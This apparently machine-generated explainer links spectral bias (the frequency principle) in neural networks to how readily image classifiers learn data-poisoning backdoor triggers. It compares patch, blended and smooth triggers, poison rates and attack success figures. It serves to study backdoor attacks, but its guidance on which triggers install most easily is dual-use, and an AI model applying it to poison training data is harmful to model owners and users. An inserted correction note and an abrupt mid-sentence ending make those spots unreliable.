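# Spectral bias and the learnability of backdoor triggers

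## What do "learnable trigger" and "frequency" mean?

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a machine-learning model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually install backdoors through data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the model's training data.

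Spectral bias, also known as the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part. Gradient descent, the method used to train most networks, adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its error. Spectral bias might explain why networks learn some triggers very fast and others only slowly. Whether it is a good explanation depends on what "learned fast" and "frequency" mean, and the research literature uses both terms in more than one way.

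### A poisoned training set

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 training images, which are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one of ten labels such as airplane, frog or truck. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) stamped a small grid on a tenth of the images and changed their labels to airplane. The grid is the trigger, airplane is the target label, and 10% is the poison rate. They then trained an ordinary image classifier on the mixture of clean and poisoned images for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data.

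The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label, and here it was 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model labels correctly. It was 85.43%, compared with 89.12% for the same kind of network trained on unpoisoned images. So the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by almost four points, which an owner without a clean model for comparison would probably not notice. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under one protocol, defines both measures in the same way.

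*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes triggers more abstractly, for theoretical work. It treats an image as a vector $X$ with one entry per pixel value. With probability $\rho$, called the poison rate, the attacker replaces a clean example $(X, Y)$ with $(X + \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is the trigger and its Euclidean length $\|\eta\|$ is the trigger norm. The paper defines an attack as successful when the poisoned model's errors on clean inputs and on triggered inputs both stay within a constant factor of a clean model's error on clean inputs.

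This description assumes the trigger adds the same vector to every image. Real triggers often differ slightly from that.

A patch trigger is a small local pattern, typically a white square in a corner of the image. It overwrites the pixels under it, so the size of the change depends on their original values. BadNets is the best-known attack that uses a patch trigger, and many papers call the patch itself BadNets.

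A blended trigger is a whole second image mixed faintly into the original. If $x$ is the original image, $t$ the second image and $\alpha$ a small weight, the poisoned image is $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$. The classic choice for $t$ is a Hello Kitty cartoon, which appears faintly over a traffic sign or a face. Li and colleagues instead blended in random pixels, which look like faint static. The word "blended" therefore describes how the attacker inserts the trigger, and the trigger itself can be coarse or fine-grained.

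A smooth trigger has no sharp edges or fine texture. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built one by starting from a blank image and repeatedly adding whatever small change pushed a trained classifier towards the target label. At every step, they ran the result through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. The finished trigger is so faint that they multiplied it by five to make it visible in print. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 97.25%, with a clean accuracy of 84.54% compared with 85.50% for the unpoisoned network.

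How conspicuous a trigger looks is a poor guide to its norm. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels changes 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colour channels) by at most 1 each, so its norm is at most $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$. An image blended in with $\alpha = 0.2$ looks fainter, but it can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 0.2 each, so its norm can reach $0.2\sqrt{3072} \approx 11.1$.

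### Measuring how readily a network learns a trigger

Trigger learnability here means how easily training installs the trigger's effect. Reasonable measures include the number of training steps until the ASR passes a level such as 90%, the ASR at the end of training for a fixed poison rate, and the smallest poison rate or trigger norm that achieves a fixed ASR.

These measures need not agree. The ASR depends on the number of steps, the poison rate and the norm all at once, and if the curves of two triggers cross, the winner depends on where one happens to look. Li and colleagues ran the same attacks at two poison rates, and four of them show the problem:

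| Trigger | ASR at 10% poison rate | ASR at 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | 100% | 99.52% |
| Blended random pixels | 100% | 99.48% |
| Sinusoidal stripes (SIG) | 99.46% | 62.13% |
| Grid plus adversarial noise (CL) | 99.83% | 54.39% |

SIG and CL are "clean-label" attacks, which means that the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. At a poison rate of 1%, SIG leads CL by almost eight points. At 10%, CL leads by only 0.37 points, which may well be chance, since Li and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs. Nearly every attack scores close to 100% at that rate, so the scores are of little use for ranking them.

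The patch and the blended trigger in the table are nearly tied even at 1%, but elsewhere they are far apart. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) compared a patch and a blended trigger at five low poison rates on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. When the images to poison were chosen at random, the patch's ASR was 4.93% at the lowest rate and 60.52% at the highest, while the blended trigger's was 66.73% and 89.96%. Judged by the smallest poison rate that works, the blended trigger was much easier to learn on that dataset.

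The speed at which a network learns a trigger also doesn't always predict the attack's final success. Wu and colleagues found cases in which a network fitted images with a patch more slowly than clean images but still ended with a high ASR. They suspect the slower fitting comes from data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, which can easily disturb such a small pattern. This seems plausible to me, since Li and colleagues switched augmentation off for their attacks and saw the loss on patched images drop almost to zero within two epochs.

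[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The suspicion is plausible, since Li and colleagues switched augmentation off for their attacks and saw the loss on patched images drop almost to zero within two epochs."]

The ranking of two triggers can reverse when the network and training recipe change, even on the same measure at the same poison rate. Li and colleagues found the patch slightly ahead of the sinusoidal stripes at a 10% poison rate. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reported 95.03% for the patch and 98.27% for the stripes, using a different network with the same CIFAR-10 images and poison rate.

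Wang and colleagues show that the smallest trigger norm that works depends on the clean data as well as on the trigger. If the clean images lie only in a flat slice of the input space, a trigger can succeed at an arbitrarily small norm. A claim that one trigger is more learnable than another is therefore incomplete without the measure, the data and the training recipe.

### Frequency across an image

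Image frequency is how fast pixel values change from one place in a picture to the next. A clear sky has low image frequency, and a fine mesh has high image frequency. The usual tool for measuring it in this field is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites a picture as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and records how much of each wave the picture contains. For a single row of $N$ pixels with values $g_0, \dots, g_{N-1}$, the amount of wave number $k$ is

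$$D_k = w_k \sum_{x=0}^{N-1} g_x \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) k\right], \qquad w_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad w_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k > 0.$$

The sum is large when the row's values rise and fall in step with the wave. Zeng and colleagues use the two-dimensional version, which multiplies by a second cosine for the vertical direction and has a different constant scale.

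A row of four pixels can be written with $+1$ for white, $-1$ for black and 0 for mid-grey. The constant row $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $D = (2, 0, 0, 0)$, so it contains only frequency zero. The alternating row $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ gives roughly $D = (0,\ 0.77,\ 0,\ 1.85)$. The squares of these coefficients add up to 4, as do the squares of the pixel values, and the fastest wave, $k = 3$, accounts for about 85% of that total. The rest is at $k = 1$ because the fastest cosine does not line up perfectly with a strict alternation. A checkerboard alternates this way in both directions, and no pattern on a pixel grid changes faster.

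Photographs are mostly low-frequency, since neighbouring pixels in them mostly have similar values. Zeng and colleagues found that patches, blended images and several other triggers add strong high-frequency components that clean photographs lack. A patch adds sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels vary more.

### Frequency of a response

The frequency principle concerns a different quantity, response frequency, which describes how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. For example, a network might have to learn the function $f(x) = \sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$, where $x$ is the input and $f(x)$ is the output. As $x$ runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, $\sin x$ completes one cycle, $\sin 3x$ completes three and $\sin 5x$ completes five, so the response frequencies are 1, 3 and 5. To go from its highest value to its lowest, $\sin x$ needs a change of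 about 3.14 in $x$, while $\sin 5x$ needs only about 0.63. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, trained a network on this function, and it fitted the three parts in order from lowest to highest frequency.

An image classifier has one input per pixel. The pictures of handwritten digits in MNIST, another standard collection, have 784 pixels each, so a classifier for them is a function $f(x_1, \dots, x_{784})$, and a response frequency is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. If $f$ has a lot of weight at frequencies whose $i$-th number is large, a slight change in the brightness of pixel $i$ may change the output a lot. An image frequency is a pair of numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, and describes a single picture independently of any classifier.

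Xu and colleagues state that by frequency they mean "response frequency NOT image (or input) frequency". This warning is easy to miss for readers who come from the backdoor literature, where Zeng and colleagues, for instance, offer "a frequency perspective" and mean image frequency throughout. The word "spectral" can cause similar confusion, because the "spectral signatures" defence against backdoors concerns the spectrum of a covariance matrix, not frequency.

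The checkerboard shows how far apart the two frequencies can be. For the row of four pixels, one can measure "how much alternation is in this row" with the score

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4).$$

A constant row scores 0, the full alternating row scores 1, and the same pattern at half strength scores one half. For a whole image, the score is a linear function that adds the pixels at the white squares of the checkerboard and subtracts those at the black squares. The score rises in a straight line as the pattern grows stronger, which is about the lowest frequency a response can have without being constant. A detector with very low response frequency can therefore pick up a pattern with the highest possible image frequency. A classifier still has to turn the score into a label, which adds a step whose steepness depends on how much the trigger changes the score.

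A low image frequency can also go with a high response frequency. A picture's average brightness is its zero-frequency component, the lowest possible image frequency, but a rule that switches the label with every one-percent rise in average brightness has a high response frequency.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in a data set by one fixed rule also shows the difference between image frequencies and response frequencies. Smooth areas such as skies turn into speckle, so the image frequencies change greatly. The response frequencies keep their sizes because the function from image to label is the same except for the order of its inputs.

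Networks often fit poisoned examples before clean ones. Li and colleagues saw this in all nine attacks whose training curves they plotted, *DLP* (2024) reports it for training accuracy early in training, and Wu and colleagues confirm it for most of their settings, but not for the small patch. The usual explanation is that the rule "trigger means target label" is simpler than the rules that tell frogs from trucks. This is hard to dispute, but also hard to test without a definition of "simpler". If "simpler" means lower response frequency, a network learns a trigger early because the rule for it varies slowly over the space of inputs. Someone who took "frequency" to mean image frequency would instead expect networks to learn patches and blended images late, because these triggers add sharp edges and extra texture.

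## Why do networks fit low frequencies first?

When a network learns $y = \sin x + \sin 2x$ from sampled points, its output is close to $\sin x at first and picks up the $\sin 2x$ term later. Xu and colleagues use this example to introduce the frequency principle, and they claim only that networks "often" fit a target from low to high frequencies.

The tendency to fit low frequencies first must come from networks themselves or from how gradient descent changes their weights, because repeated small corrections alone don't produce it. The Jacobi method, which solves large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess, removes the high-frequency part of its error first. When Xu and colleagues gave the same differential equation to a network and to the Jacobi method, the two converged in opposite orders.

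Two groups found the effect in the summer of 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) gave it its other name in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*. Rahaman's group calls the other paper "concurrent and independent".

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. In one run, all ten waves had the same height. In another, the height rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network fitted the slow waves first in both runs. The second run matters more because it rules out the explanation that training simply removes the largest part of the error first.

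### Tests on image classifiers

A sum of sine waves takes one input, while an MNIST classifier takes 784, one for each pixel. The number of possible response frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody can compute the full Fourier transform of an image classifier. Xu and colleagues worked around this in two ways.

Their projection test looks along a single direction in the space of images. They took the direction $p$ in which the training images vary most, and reduced each image $x_i$ to one number, $p \cdot x_i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if image $i$ belongs to a chosen class and 0 otherwise. The labels' content at frequency $k$ along that direction is then

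$$\hat{y}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_i\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(p\cdot x_i)\,k}.$$

The same sum over the network's outputs $h_i$ gives $\hat{h}_k$, and the relative error at frequency $k$ is $|\hat{h}_k - \hat{y}_k| / |\hat{y}_k|$. In both a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this error fell first at low frequencies. Other directions and classes gave similar results.

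A few directions out of 784 still leave most of the space unexamined. The filtering test covers all directions at once, at the price of a coarser split into "low" and "high". It replaces each label by a weighted average of all the labels, in which the images closest to $x_i$ count most:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j y_j\, e^{-|x_i - x_j|^2/(2\delta)}, \qquad C_i = \sum_j e^{-|x_i - x_j|^2/(2\delta)}, \qquad y_i^{\text{high}} = y_i - y_i^{\text{low}}.$$

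If an image has label 1 and the weighted average label around it is 0.3, its low part is 0.3 and its high part is 0.7. The width $\delta$ sets the boundary between the two. If $\delta$ is tiny, each image averages only with itself, so its whole label counts as low. If $\delta$ is huge, every image's low part is the mean label of the whole dataset. Only a scan over many widths is informative, and Xu's group ran one.

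They put the network's outputs through the same filter and computed a separate relative error for each part:

$$e_{\text{low}} = \left(\frac{\sum_i |y_i^{\text{low}} - h_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i |y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad e_{\text{high}} = \left(\frac{\sum_i |y_i^{\text{high}} - h_i^{\text{high}}|^2}{\sum_i |y_i^{\text{high}}|^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The networks were a fully connected network trained on MNIST and two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small one and the much deeper VGG16. In all three, $e_{\text{low}}$ fell much faster than $e_{\text{high}}$.

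Both tests measure relative error, which is a weakness because low frequencies dominate the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. An error of a given absolute size therefore looks smaller at low frequencies, regardless of how the network learns. The sine-wave experiment with rising amplitudes addresses this problem for functions of one input variable, but not for images.

Rahaman and colleagues tested images differently. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart, but added to the correct labels a wave of the form $\beta \sin(k\|x\|)$, which ripples outwards through the space of images. A low-frequency wave hurt the network's performance on held-out images, while a high-frequency wave hardly affected the best score it reached, because the network learned the digits before it learned the wave. Xu and colleagues object that this method contaminates the labels, and that the experiment covers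 only one modest fully connected network with a squared-error loss. Both objections are fair, but the two approaches have different weaknesses and their results agree, which makes the principle fairly convincing for image classifiers of that period.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found the bias in more modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. It also found that changes to training that improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class, so a trained classifier's smoothness depends on where in the input space it is measured.

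### The kernel explanation

The most developed explanation starts from a single step of gradient descent. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $r_j = y_j - f(x_j)$ the error that remains on training example $j$. Let $\nabla f(x_j)$ be the list of numbers that describes how the output at $x_j$ responds to each weight. With a squared-error loss and step size $\eta$, one step changes the weights by $\eta \sum_j r_j \nabla f(x_j)$. To a first approximation, the output at another example $x_i$ then changes by

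$$\eta \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, r_j, \qquad K(x_i, x_j) = \nabla f(x_i) \cdot \nabla f(x_j).$$

In the wide-network limit, $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Each weight in a very wide network changes very little during training, so $K$ stays almost constant.

With $K$ constant, the errors evolve in a simple way. Write them as a vector $r$ and the kernel values as a matrix. Each step turns $r$ into $(I - \eta K)r$. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training examples that $K$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. Each step multiplies the amount of that pattern in the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and after $t$ steps the remaining share is

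$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

Patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear faster. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. Their result covers two-layer networks and any data distribution, if the network is wide enough and the training set is large enough.

Rapidly varying patterns have small eigenvalues because a training step on one example also moves the output at nearby inputs in the same direction. These changes add up when the error has the same sign across a neighbourhood, but they mostly cancel when the sign alternates from one example to the next, so the step reduces the error very little.

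Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, turned this into numbers. They placed the training inputs evenly around a circle and took a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The kernel then depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two inputs:

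$$K(\theta) = \frac{1}{4\pi}(1 + \cos\theta)(\pi - |\theta|).$$

It is largest for identical inputs and falls to zero for opposite ones. Since it looks the same from every point of the circle, its eigenvectors are ordinary sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue for frequency $k$ is the kernel's own Fourier coefficient at $k$:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1}{\pi^2} + \frac{1}{8}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2} \ \ (k \text{ even}), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2k^2} \ \ (k \ge 3 \text{ odd}).$$

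For large $k$, both formulas are approximately $1/(\pi^2k^2)$, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes roughly a hundred times as long to fit. The $1/k^2$ decay comes from the sharp peak of $K$ at $\theta = 0$, because a kink in a curve always makes its Fourier coefficients shrink at this rate.

The opening example fits this setting if $x$ is the angle on the circle. To bring a wave down to 1% of its initial error, training needs $e^{-\eta\lambda t} = 0.01$, which gives $t = \ln 100/(\eta\lambda) \approx 4.61/(\eta\lambda)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, where $\eta$ also absorbs a scale factor common to all the eigenvalues, the times are:

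| Response frequency | Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | about 203 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | about 818 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | about 44,100 |

At step 203, about 32% of the error in $\sin 2x$ remains, compared with only 1% of the error in $\sin x$. A plot of the output at that step would look like a slightly distorted $\sin x$.

Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on single waves until the error fell to 5%. Training time grew as $k^{1.94}$ for the two-layer network, very close to the predicted $k^2$. The derivation does not cover the two deeper networks they trained, but training time grew at similar rates for those, as $k^{1.94}$ with five hidden layers and as $k^{2.11}$ with ten layers and skip connections.

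The theory predicts the size of the gaps between learning times less well. In another of their runs, a network learned a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It had fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs but the whole function only after about 22,000, a ratio of 440. The ratio predicted from the eigenvalues is about 15. This comparison is loose, since they give no error threshold for either time, but it is a reason to trust the predicted order more than the predicted times.

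Images have far more dimensions than a circle. For inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional sphere, functions called spherical harmonics take the place of waves. Basri and colleagues expect the training time to grow roughly as $k^d$ once $k$ is large. For images, however, $d$ is in the hundreds or thousands, and the low values of $k$ are the interesting ones. Cao and colleagues give a more useful lower bound on the eigenvalue for that case, which is constant at frequency 1, of order $1/d$ at frequency 2, and of order $1/d^2$ at frequency 3. Functions of frequency 1 on a sphere are the linear ones, which are weighted sums of the inputs. If real eigenvalues behave roughly like these lower bounds, networks learn linear functions much faster than anything else except constants.

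### What the activation function contributes

Another explanation needs no kernel and begins with the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. Xu and colleagues work it out for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, whose output is $h(x) = \sum_j a_j \tanh(w_j x + b_j)$. The tanh curve is a smooth step from $-1$ to $1$. In Fourier space, the contribution of a unit with weight $w$ at frequency $k$ is proportional to

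$$\frac{1}{\sinh\left(\pi k / 2|w|\right)},$$

which falls exponentially as $k$ grows, and falls faster when $w$ is small. A unit with $w = 0.5$ contributes about 4% as much at frequency 2 as at frequency 1. With $w = 3$ the figure is about 44%.

The gradient shows the same decay. The squared-error loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each frequency, and the gradient of each loss with respect to a unit's output weight $a_j$ is proportional to the unit's contribution at that frequency. While the weights are small, low frequencies therefore account for nearly all of the gradient, so training mainly reduces the error at those frequencies. Xu's group proved that, given two unfitted frequencies, the lower one has the larger gradient in every parameter for at least a fraction $1 - Ce^{-c/\delta}$ of the weight settings within a distance $\delta$ of zero, where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants.

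The theorem covers only small weights, and networks usually start with small weights that grow during training. So the bias should be strongest early on, and a network that starts with large weights should show less of it.

ReLU has a kink where tanh is smooth, so its Fourier content falls off more slowly. For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, Rahaman and colleagues showed that the content falls as $k^{-d-1}$ in almost every direction. In a few special directions, perpendicular to the boundaries where units switch on and off, it can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$. Both rates are eventually much slower than exponential decay. Consistent with this, *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper that uses spectral bias, states that the strength of the bias "depends crucially on the activation function" and that ReLU and its relatives weaken it.

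The two explanations are closely related, because an eigenvalue of the kernel measures how strongly the gradient can act on an error pattern, and the activation function determines how much fast variation the gradient contains. The kernel explanation gives training times but assumes a very wide network. The activation explanation doesn't need that assumption but describes only the start of training.

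### Parity, a function that networks should find hard

If low frequencies are easy to learn, a function made only of high frequencies should be hard to learn. The standard example is the parity function, which outputs the product of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each $+1$ or $-1$. Flipping any single input flips the output. With two inputs, the values at the four corners of a square alternate like a checkerboard, though this pattern is in the space of inputs rather than in an image.

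The Fourier transform of parity has magnitude $\prod_j |\sin 2\pi k_j|$. This is 1 when every frequency $k_j$ is 1/4, and it approaches zero as the frequencies do. With ten inputs and every $k_j$ at 0.05, it is below 0.00001.

Xu and colleagues trained a network on the parity of ten inputs, using 200 of the 1,024 possible points. The trained network's Fourier transform differed from the parity function's at almost every frequency, and the network generalised badly to unseen points. They attribute this to aliasing, in which a sparse sample of a high-frequency function can look like a sample of a lower-frequency one. The 200-point sample contained low frequencies that parity lacks, and on their account the network learned those first and used them to fit the training data.

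This result concerns generalisation rather than learning speed, so it supports the principle only indirectly. The difficulty also depends on how many inputs the rule involves. The parity of a single input, for example, is just that input, which is a linear function and among the easiest functions to learn.

### Where the principle weakens

The circle calculation assumes evenly spread data, but real datasets are dense in some regions and sparse in others. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) found that on a circle, the time to learn a wave of frequency $\kappa$ in a region grows as $\kappa^2/p$, where $p$ is the density of training points there. When they trained a network on data with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. The fit was rougher on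 a sphere, where the network learned a region four times as dense 2.99 times as fast, a gap they attributed to sampling.

Within a region of even density, a network therefore learns low frequencies before high ones, but this order can fail between regions. By the formula, a wave of frequency 2 in a crowded region takes no longer to learn than a wave of frequency 1 in a region with a quarter of the density. A network can therefore learn fine detail in one region before it learns the broad outline in another. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias towards low frequencies persists under more general uneven distributions.

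The shape of the data affects the bias, as does its density. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with a chosen number of petals, and trained a network to learn waves that ran along the curve. The bias toward low frequencies was weaker when the flower had more petals. Points at nearby positions along a flower can be far apart in the plane, so a wave that oscillates quickly along the curve can come from a function that varies slowly across the plane. The bias depends on the function's frequency in the input space, which can be much lower than the wave's frequency along the curve.

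Some exceptions come from the architecture. Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the adjustable constants added inside each unit, cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards on the circle. Such a network learns $\cos 4\theta$ but fails on the lower-frequency $\cos 3\theta$. Adding bias terms removes this limitation. The case is artificial, but it shows that a network can't learn even a low-frequency function if it can't represent it.

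The strength of the bias can also be adjusted. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) describes it as severe when the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and mild when they are close together, so a design that narrows their range should weaken it. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists two other ways to adjust it, which are choosing the starting weights with frequency in mind and training with a Sobolev norm, a loss that can count errors in a function's slope as well as in its values. Fast waves have steep slopes, so this loss gives them more weight.

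Within the kernel theory, Basri and colleagues found that deep networks learn the lowest frequencies at more similar speeds than shallow networks do, with frequencies 6 to 10 learned almost as fast as 1 to 5. At high frequencies, training time grows with frequency at the same rate for every depth, so lower frequencies again have an advantage.

The other effect lies outside the kernel theory. Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, cut trained networks in two. The layers before the cut turn an image into a list of features, and the layers after it map those features to the label. They used the Gaussian filter again to measure the frequency of the function the later layers have to fit. They compared four variants of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The variants had different numbers of convolutional layers but ended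 in the same two fully connected layers.

Before training, the final layers had a higher-frequency task in the deeper variants than in the shallow ones. During training, the task moved towards low frequencies faster in the deeper variants, which reversed the order. The same happened from layer to layer inside a single fully connected network on MNIST. Xu and Zhou call this the deep frequency principle and propose it as the reason deeper networks need fewer epochs. The evidence is correlational, because the deeper variants had both the lower-frequency task and the faster training, and nobody varied one while holding the other fixed.

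If they are right, the early layers rearrange the data so that a rule that varied quickly over the pixels varies slowly over the features. A rule with a high response frequency at the pixels may therefore become easy to learn midway through training, once the network has built the right features. The kernel theory cannot account for this, because it assumes that the features hardly change. Basri and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the required widths unrealistic, and that kernel models still do somewhat worse than ordinary networks. *Spectral methods* (2026), a survey, accepts the kernel as an explanation only "for certain situations".

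### Other optimisers, and transformers

The kernel derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but practitioners usually use Adam instead, which rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam in their early sine-wave experiments. Xu and colleagues name stochastic gradient descent in their main text for the filtering tests, but list Adam for the same networks in their appendix. The observed order therefore doesn't depend on plain gradient descent, although the formula $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ does.

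*Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) states that Adam, its variant AdamW and the newer optimiser Muon all show spectral bias, with high frequencies lagging "by orders of magnitude". It mainly studies networks that take a position in an image and return the colour there. In these networks, unlike in classifiers, response frequency is the same as image frequency because the input is a position in the image, so spectral bias blurs the picture.

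The paper attributes the bias to a lack of curvature information, or how the gradient changes from place to place, and proposes an optimiser that uses it. However, *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the bias under L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which estimate curvature. The kernel picture suggests that both could be right. A step with exact curvature would in effect divide each error pattern by its eigenvalue, so all of them would shrink at the same rate. A quasi-Newton method estimates curvature roughly from its recent steps, so it may correct only part of the imbalance.

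Muon is a harder case, partly because "spectral" can also refer to singular values, the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions. Muon adjusts each weight matrix by an update whose singular values are all roughly equal. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) contains a "spectral-bias theorem", but it concerns the spectrum of singular values and has no bearing on response frequency. The paper's experiments also suggest that results may not carry over from one architecture to another. Muon achieved a lower validation loss than AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW did better on a small transformer for images.

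*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that an idealised form of Muon loses the "simplicity bias" of gradient descent, and that Adam loses it too. In a small attention layer, the component that lets a transformer relate the parts of its input to each other, the idealised Muon used every attention head. Yet networks trained with Adam fitted slow waves before fast ones in the 2018 experiments. An optimiser can therefore lack the bias towards few active parts and still have the bias towards low response frequency.

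For transformers, some researchers measure a function's sensitivity, which is how readily its output changes when a single part of the input changes. Sensitivity suits text better than Fourier frequency because words don't vary continuously. Parity is the most sensitive function. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) cites a 2025 paper titled *Transformers learn low sensitivity functions*. That title describes the functions that transformers learn, whereas the frequency principle concerns the order in which training fits the parts of a function. The two claims are compatible, but neither implies the other.

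## What does the frequency principle predict for a trigger?

Spectral bias concerns functions, so its predictions for a trigger depend on the function that a poisoned training set describes. Let $c(x)$ be the true label of a clean image $x$, $t$ the target label and $\eta$ the trigger. A perfectly backdoored classifier $g$ satisfies

$$g(x) = c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad g(x+\eta) = t$$

for every clean image. Suppose the target label is airplane, and the classifier gives each image an airplane score between 0 and 1. For a picture of a frog, the score has to be 0 without the trigger and 1 with it. For a picture of an airplane it has to be 1 either way, so the trigger adds something to learn only outside the target class.

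In a real training set, clean and triggered images can overlap. In the description of poisoning by Wang and colleagues, with poison rate $\rho$ and a density $p(x)$ of clean images at $x$, Bayes' rule gives the share of training images at $x$ that carry the trigger:

$$b(x) = \frac{\rho\,p(x-\eta)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,p(x-\eta)}.$$

The network should output the target label where $b(x)$ is close to 1 and the true label where it is close to 0. It therefore has to learn both the clean classes and a trigger detector $b$. If $b$ varies quickly with $x$, spectral bias should delay learning of the backdoor.

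### A fainter trigger needs a steeper function

Along the straight line from a frog picture to its triggered copy, the airplane score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $\|\eta\|$, the trigger norm, so its slope must reach at least $1/\|\eta\|$ somewhere. If the rise is half a cycle of a sine wave, the response frequency is $\pi/\|\eta\|$. This is an inference from the definition of a trigger, not a published theorem.

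A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixel values, so a change of size $a$ in every pixel has norm $a\sqrt{1024} = 32a$. Three triggers then compare as follows:

| Trigger | Norm | Least slope | Frequency of a half-cycle rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, contrast 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| Whole-image pattern, amplitude 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Whole-image pattern, amplitude 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 9.8 |

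The prediction is almost the same for the conspicuous patch and the faint pattern. Only the size of each pixel's change enters the norm, so image frequency doesn't affect the prediction, and the pattern could be a uniform brightening or a checkerboard. If training time grows with the square of the response frequency, as it does for waves on a circle, the pattern of amplitude 0.01 should take about a hundred times as long to learn as the one of amplitude 0.1.

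Stronger triggers tend to work better. Wang and colleagues stamped a square patch on CIFAR-10 images. When they raised its pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale from 0 to 255, the ASR on a ResNet rose from 87% to 99%. However, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical analysis of poisoned linear classifiers, found that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength, because the loss function responds little to examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin.

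However, the steepness argument fails when we compare triggers with ordinary classes. Two grey pictures whose pixels typically differ by 0.25 are 8 apart, so a classifier can switch between them over a distance of 8, but it has to detect the patch within a distance of 3. By this reasoning, networks should learn the clean classes before the trigger, but in practice they often fit the poisoned examples first.

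### Why a steep ramp can be enough

The weak point in the argument is the sine wave. A wave has to come down again, while a ramp can keep rising. Consider the linear score

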